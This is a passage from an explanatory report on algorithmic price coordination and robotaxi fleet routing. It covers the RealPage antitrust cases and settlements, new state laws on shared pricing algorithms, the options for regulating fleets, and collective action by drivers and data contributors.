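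The register would also have to specify what kind of link it records. If it named only the model, it would group thousands of unrelated shops together. If it named only the owner, two landlords who let one vendor set their rents would look independent. To distinguish the arrangements described at the start, an identifier needs to name the owner, the vendor that makes the decisions and the underlying model.

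Identifiers can harm the people they are supposed to protect. A shop that recognises a customer's agent on every visit can record which prices the agent accepted and use them to personalise the next offer. One way to avoid this is to give the shop a different code on each visit and let only the register link the codes.

| Method | Data needed | What a positive result shows | Where it fails | Accuracy |
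| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road counts | Total traffic on each road, travel-time formulas, fleet size and objective | How many fleet cars are on each road | Hidden fleets, many social or altruistic fleets, routes fixed in advance | A 10-car miscount shifts the estimate by 13 cars in the example; no field test |
| Adoption test | Subscribers, their prices, costs and demand | Subscribers' prices rise with their number, as under an agreement | Vendor's mistakes, cost differences, too little variation | No measured error rate |
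| Querying the program | The program at different subscription rates | The program raises prices almost everywhere as more firms join | No access, no old versions | No measured error rate |
| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and recorded odds, and a range of costs | The seller passed up profit | Overstated costs, short records, coordination visible only across sellers | At most 5% errors in the example, with about 170 billion decisions |
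| Similarity and timing | Actions of many accounts over time | The accounts have something in common | Shared news, shared vendor or shared model | 5% false alarms with a threshold of 0.50 to 0.81 in Ethereum auctions |
| Ownership records and agent identifiers | A register that someone checks | Who registered the account or agent | Front companies, borrowed keys, unregistered agents | Depends on how well the register checks its entries |

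## What can regulators require of fleet operators?

Regulators can inspect a vendor's code, stop it from pooling its clients' confidential data, and make robotaxi operators report crashes. They have much less power over an operator that owns its whole fleet, because competition law mainly targets agreements between separate firms. Neither federal nor California rules require a robotaxi operator to disclose what its routing software is designed to achieve.

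### Why a single owner needs no agreement

Suppose the two landlords from the earlier example agree to charge $1,100 instead of $1,000. That is price-fixing, which can be a crime in the United States. If one landlord buys the other's building and charges $1,100 in both, tenants pay just as much, but it isn't price-fixing because a firm can't conspire with itself. The US Supreme Court applied this principle to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary in *Copperweld* (1984), so an operator doesn't create an agreement by dividing its fleet among such subsidiaries.

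Merger control can stop a fleet operator from buying a rival. When RealPage bought its rival Lease Rent Options in 2017, the deal could have joined two groups of landlords into one, which Calder-Wang and Kim estimate would have roughly doubled the cost of coordination to tenants. US authorities didn't block it. They also have no merger to review when a fleet grows by adding cars, as Waymo's does.

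Laws against the abuse of a dominant position apply to single firms, but in the US a monopolist may generally charge high prices as long as it doesn't exclude competitors unlawfully. EU law does forbid unfair prices, though authorities rarely bring such cases. Either way, an operator with a tenth of a city's traffic is unlikely to count as dominant.

Consumer law can require honesty about prices. New York makes companies tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* (2025) reports that the rule survived a free-speech challenge. The rule doesn't seem to cover random price tests like Instacart's, because they don't need personal data.

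Traffic law applies to each car separately, so police can act against a robotaxi that blocks a junction, but not against a hundred robotaxis that each take a legal route and together slow everyone else down.

### The case against RealPage

Rental software is easier to regulate because the landlords are separate firms. The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the claims that landlords agreed with RealPage to share and use confidential data, that they agreed to use software designed to align their prices, and that RealPage monopolised the market for such software.

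RealPage estimates its share of that market at 80% or more, according to the amended complaint reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The complaint quotes a RealPage vice president saying that landlords who used the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". It also describes limits that favoured increases, because recommended rents could exceed a ceiling based on competitors' rents but could not fall below the matching floor.

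RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal the following May, according to Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The company didn't have to admit wrongdoing. These are the main terms:

| Part of the software | What RealPage must do |
| --- | --- |
| Daily recommendations | Use only public data and the building owner's own confidential data, with narrow exceptions |
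| Training | Use confidential data only if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from a current lease |
| Local differences | Keep existing models from distinguishing areas smaller than a state, and new ones trained on confidential data from distinguishing areas within the country at all |
| Price limits | If rents can go 5% above the ceiling, let them go 5% below the floor, with the landlord choosing the percentage |
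| Automatic acceptance | Let each landlord choose the settings, and never require or reward acceptance |
| Supervision | Pay for a monitor for at least three years and let the Justice Department inspect the code |

One exception helps owners of new buildings. If an owner has less than two years of usable records, the program may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area. The judgment lasts seven years, though the Justice Department can end it after four.

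A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* said the settlement "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm Morris, Manning & Martin likewise told landlords in *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025) that they could continue "mostly with business as usual". RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company believes its use of data has lowered rents and reduced vacancies.

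The settlement restricts the program's data more tightly than it restricts the program's objective. In the two-landlord example, a vendor that tested higher rents in both buildings at once could still arrive at $1,100 by mistake, using only each building's own records. The settlement allows the program to correct this error using the neighbour's advertised rent, but doesn't clearly require it to. The Justice Department would have to look for the error in the code.

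A settlement proposed in July 2026 would limit how Willow Bridge, one of the property managers, uses confidential data in its own pricing software. Under the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), the software could pool this data across buildings only if they have the same owner.

### Payments to renters and cases still open

Renters had brought their own class action. On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, which represents the renters. People who rented an affected apartment between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim until 29 January 2027. The firm says the case continues against other defendants.

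If landlords had charged an extra $24.90 a month on all 4.2 million apartments for those 85 months, tenants would have paid about $8.9 billion more. The settlements come to about 4% of that, or $86 per apartment, before lawyers' fees. The comparison is rough because it applies a 2019 estimate for ten cities to the whole country over seven years, and some of the extra rent may have been lawful. But if the estimate is even close, payments of this size are a weak deterrent.

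Nine states are still suing RealPage in North Carolina. The company argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims pointless, but the court refused to dismiss the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The landlord LivCor has paid the states $7 million and agreed to stop using other landlords' confidential data.

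The District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington have separate cases. A judge ruled that they can seek fines and court orders but not compensation for residents, because the renters' settlements already cover that (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). D.C. has settled with several landlords, including two that agreed in June 2026 to pay $1.4 million (Brown, 2026, *D.C. Wins $1.4 Million Settlement in RealPage Rent-Fixing Case*). Its trial was due to start in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date.

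### Hotels that used the same software

Sharing a vendor isn't illegal by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests sued casino hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that took room-price recommendations from the same company. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the guests in August 2025.

By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. The court therefore considered only whether the hotels' separate licences with the vendor, taken together, restrained competition. It found that they didn't. Each hotel could reject the recommendations, and the guests didn't allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

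The ruling still allows a case like the one against RealPage, which rests on pooled confidential data and on agreements to align prices. But it makes statistical evidence less useful on its own, because the guests would still need to show an unlawful agreement even if a conduct test showed that hotels priced as though they had one owner.

### New laws on shared pricing algorithms

California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes that somewhat easier in state cases. The law makes it unlawful to "use or distribute a common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal conspiracy, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* explains that the law defines such an algorithm as any method that at least two persons share and that uses competitors' data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence" prices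 or other terms of sale.

AB 325 also forbids coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommendation. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) explains that a plaintiff in federal court generally has to allege facts that rule out independent decisions. AB 325 removes that requirement for claims under California's competition law, though the plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy later. The change matters because separate programs can reach high prices independently.

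An early draft of AB 325 would have banned algorithms that use competitors' confidential data, but lawmakers dropped the ban. A related law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025). Neither change affects a firm that uses its own pricing program in all its branches. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that AB 325 covers only separate firms that share an algorithm.

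New York's law covers only homes but goes further. Since 15 December 2025, it has barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents by following the recommendations of certain software. The ban covers software that collects and processes data from two or more landlords and then recommends "rental prices, lease renewal terms, ideal occupancy levels or other lease terms", as quoted by Newsday. Processing includes training an algorithm, so the law appears to forbid some uses of old data that the federal settlement allows.

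RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech rights by restricting lawful advice (Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025)). The state replies that it is regulating anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use the recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement. It filed its last brief for dismissal in February 2026 (MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026)).

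Congress has not passed an equivalent statute. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill reintroduced in the Senate in January 2025, would presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive data through a pricing algorithm. The EU relies on its general ban on anticompetitive agreements. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, feeding sensitive data into a shared algorithm can be an unlawful exchange of information.

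### What robotaxi operators have to report

A federal order revised in June 2025 requires operators to report the most serious crashes of automated vehicles within five days, including those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, and to report many lesser crashes monthly. Recall notices also describe faults in the driving software, such as faults involving school buses and closed freeway lanes.

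California collects more data, including quarterly reports to its utilities commission on trips, miles with and without passengers, and stopped cars, though the public sees only part of this. A state law, AB 1777, whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency services can also tell an operator to keep its fleet out of an area, and the operator has two minutes to redirect its cars. Such an order might have helped the San Francisco ambulance if the cars could still move.

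Operators' reports to regulators include a fleet's crashes and stoppages but little about its effect on traffic. Operators don't have to disclose all their cars' routes, or whether their software minimises the fleet's travel time, everyone's travel time or something else. A city that doesn't know a fleet's size and objective can't work out from traffic counts where the fleet's cars are.

Complete route data would show when an operator sends cars by a slower road, but not whether this harms anyone. The selfish operator at the two bridges, for example, does this too and saves the commuters time. To measure harm, the city would also need other drivers' travel times before and after the fleet changes its routing.

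Regulators can feasibly collect trip data from fleet operators. New York City's taxi regulator already receives pick-up and drop-off times and locations from the large ride-hail companies. Full routes carry a greater privacy risk. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of 1.5 million phone records. To limit that risk, a regulator could store the data securely and publish only totals for each road and hour.

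### Which remedies fit which problem

| Remedy | What it addresses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on pooled data | A vendor that uses rivals' secrets to align prices | Slower and less accurate pricing |
| Tolls equal to the delay imposed | Delay that a car causes strangers | Drivers pay more unless the city returns the money |
| Duties on the fleet's objective | Harm that follows from the operator's goal | Worse results for the fleet's own customers |
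| Caps on fleet share | Market power and simultaneous failures | Fewer benefits from large fleets |
| Audit access | Hidden objectives and errors | Skilled staff and a risk to trade secrets |
| Disclosure of common control | Agents that only look independent | Paperwork, privacy risks and possible help to cartels |

Limits on pooling data between owners could have raised some tenants' rents in 2009, when buildings that used pricing software charged less than others. Some of that difference may have come from each building's own records, which the software could still use under such limits. The limits also would not stop an owner from pooling data across its own buildings.

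Tolls work best for traffic. On roads A and B, travel times are lowest overall with 597 cars on A and 403 on B. At that split, one more car on A would delay the others by 14.3 minutes in total, and one more on B by 7.6 minutes. If an hour is worth $15, the tolls should be $3.56 on A and $1.90 on B. Ordinary drivers who count both time and money would then divide themselves this way. Compared with having no tolls, each driver would be $2.50 worse off after paying, but about 40 cents better off if the city shares the revenue equally.

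An operator already takes into account the delay its cars cause one another, so it should pay only for the delay they cause others. If it owns 300 of the cars on A, the correct toll for each is $1.77, half what a commuter pays. An operator that owned all 1,000 cars and paid the full toll would send only about 546 via A, which is too few. In *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (2002), Brueckner makes the same argument for airlines. The discount makes economic sense, but it favours the largest operator over its smaller competitors.

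Real tolls are much cruder. New York City's congestion charge, introduced in January 2025, adds a flat $1.50 to ride-hail trips in the busiest part of Manhattan. Because the charge is the same throughout the zone, it gives operators no reason to choose less crowded streets there, and because it applies only to passenger trips, it doesn't discourage empty driving. A per-mile charge that varied by road and hour would address both problems, but the city would need to track the cars.

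Because a fleet has a single owner, a city could directly require the fleet to optimize for everyone's travel time, or to train its cars with a reward that includes the delay they cause. This can make the fleet's own journeys longer, as Battifarano and Qian's social fleet in Sioux Falls showed. Its customers might leave for a rival unless every fleet had the same duty or the city paid for the lost time.

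Compliance would be hard to check by counting cars. In the simulated traffic, when a fleet of 100 switches from a selfish to a social objective, the count on road A changes by only 38 cars. Ordinary changes in traffic could easily hide that difference, so the city would probably have to inspect the fleet's program.

Regulators could require a pricing vendor to maximise each client's profit separately. But a rule without exceptions would also forbid useful coordination, such as the taxi booking platform that Luxembourg's competition authority exempted because it reduced empty trips.

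A cap on the share one fleet can control is better suited to pricing than to routing. Eschenbaum found signs of joint bidding by Australian batteries only where one vendor handled more than about 30% of the relevant capacity, so a cap below that level might prevent joint bidding in that market. On roads A and B, a selfish fleet slows human drivers while it is small and helps them once it exceeds about 28% of traffic, so a 20% cap could keep it at a size that slows them. The cap would still limit how many cars could stop together in a blackout, but it might also keep cars off the road that crash less often than human drivers do.

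Access to an operator's pricing program is more useful to regulators than more price records, because they can test the program directly instead of waiting for billions of pricing decisions. Operators would have to keep old versions of the program, and regulators would need staff who could understand them.

Requiring operators to disclose which agents are under common control is an easier first step, but regulators should be careful about what else they publish. In 1993, Denmark began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers actually charged, hoping to increase competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, probably because suppliers could now see one another's discounts. A public register could name each fleet's operator and vendor without revealing the fleet's current prices.

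### When people coordinate too

People can also act together without waiting for a regulator. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that change their own data so that a company's model learns a pattern they choose. For example, freelancers could all add the same unusual formatting to résumés that list a certain skill. The model may then associate the formatting with that skill.

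The group can be small if the pattern is rare. Suppose it supplies a fraction *α* of the training data, and a fraction *ξ* of everyone else's data contains the pattern by chance. If the model learns the data perfectly, the group's success rate is at least

1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*

If the group supplies one record in a thousand and the pattern appears in one in ten thousand of the other records, the group succeeds at least 90% of the time. In experiments with tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform, small groups could also have a large effect. But the company can filter out the pattern once it notices it, and the method gives people no control over a program that doesn't learn from their data.

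Ride-hail drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington have used a simpler method. They switched off their apps together shortly before flights landed, waited for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and switched them back on, so passengers paid more. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) used a game-theoretic model to show when this is profitable for drivers. It also found similar fare patterns at some of the 137 locations it examined across 59 urban areas, though fares alone can't prove that drivers planned a shortage.

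Such groups have the same weakness as a cartel, because members can gain by not cooperating. In the #DeclineNow campaign, DoorDash couriers refused low-paying orders so that the platform would offer them again for more money, but couriers who didn't take part could accept the improved offers. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found in a model that couriers as a whole always gained, but that an individual benefited from taking part only if there weren't many more couriers than orders. A platform that adds robotaxis increases supply relative to demand, which weakens this kind of collective action.

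A hundred self-employed drivers who go offline together to raise fares risk an accusation of price-fixing, but an operator can do the same with a hundred of its own robotaxis because it needs no agreement with anyone. Massachusetts voters in 2024 and California in 2025 approved a partial remedy that lets ride-hail drivers form unions and bargain with the platforms under state supervision.
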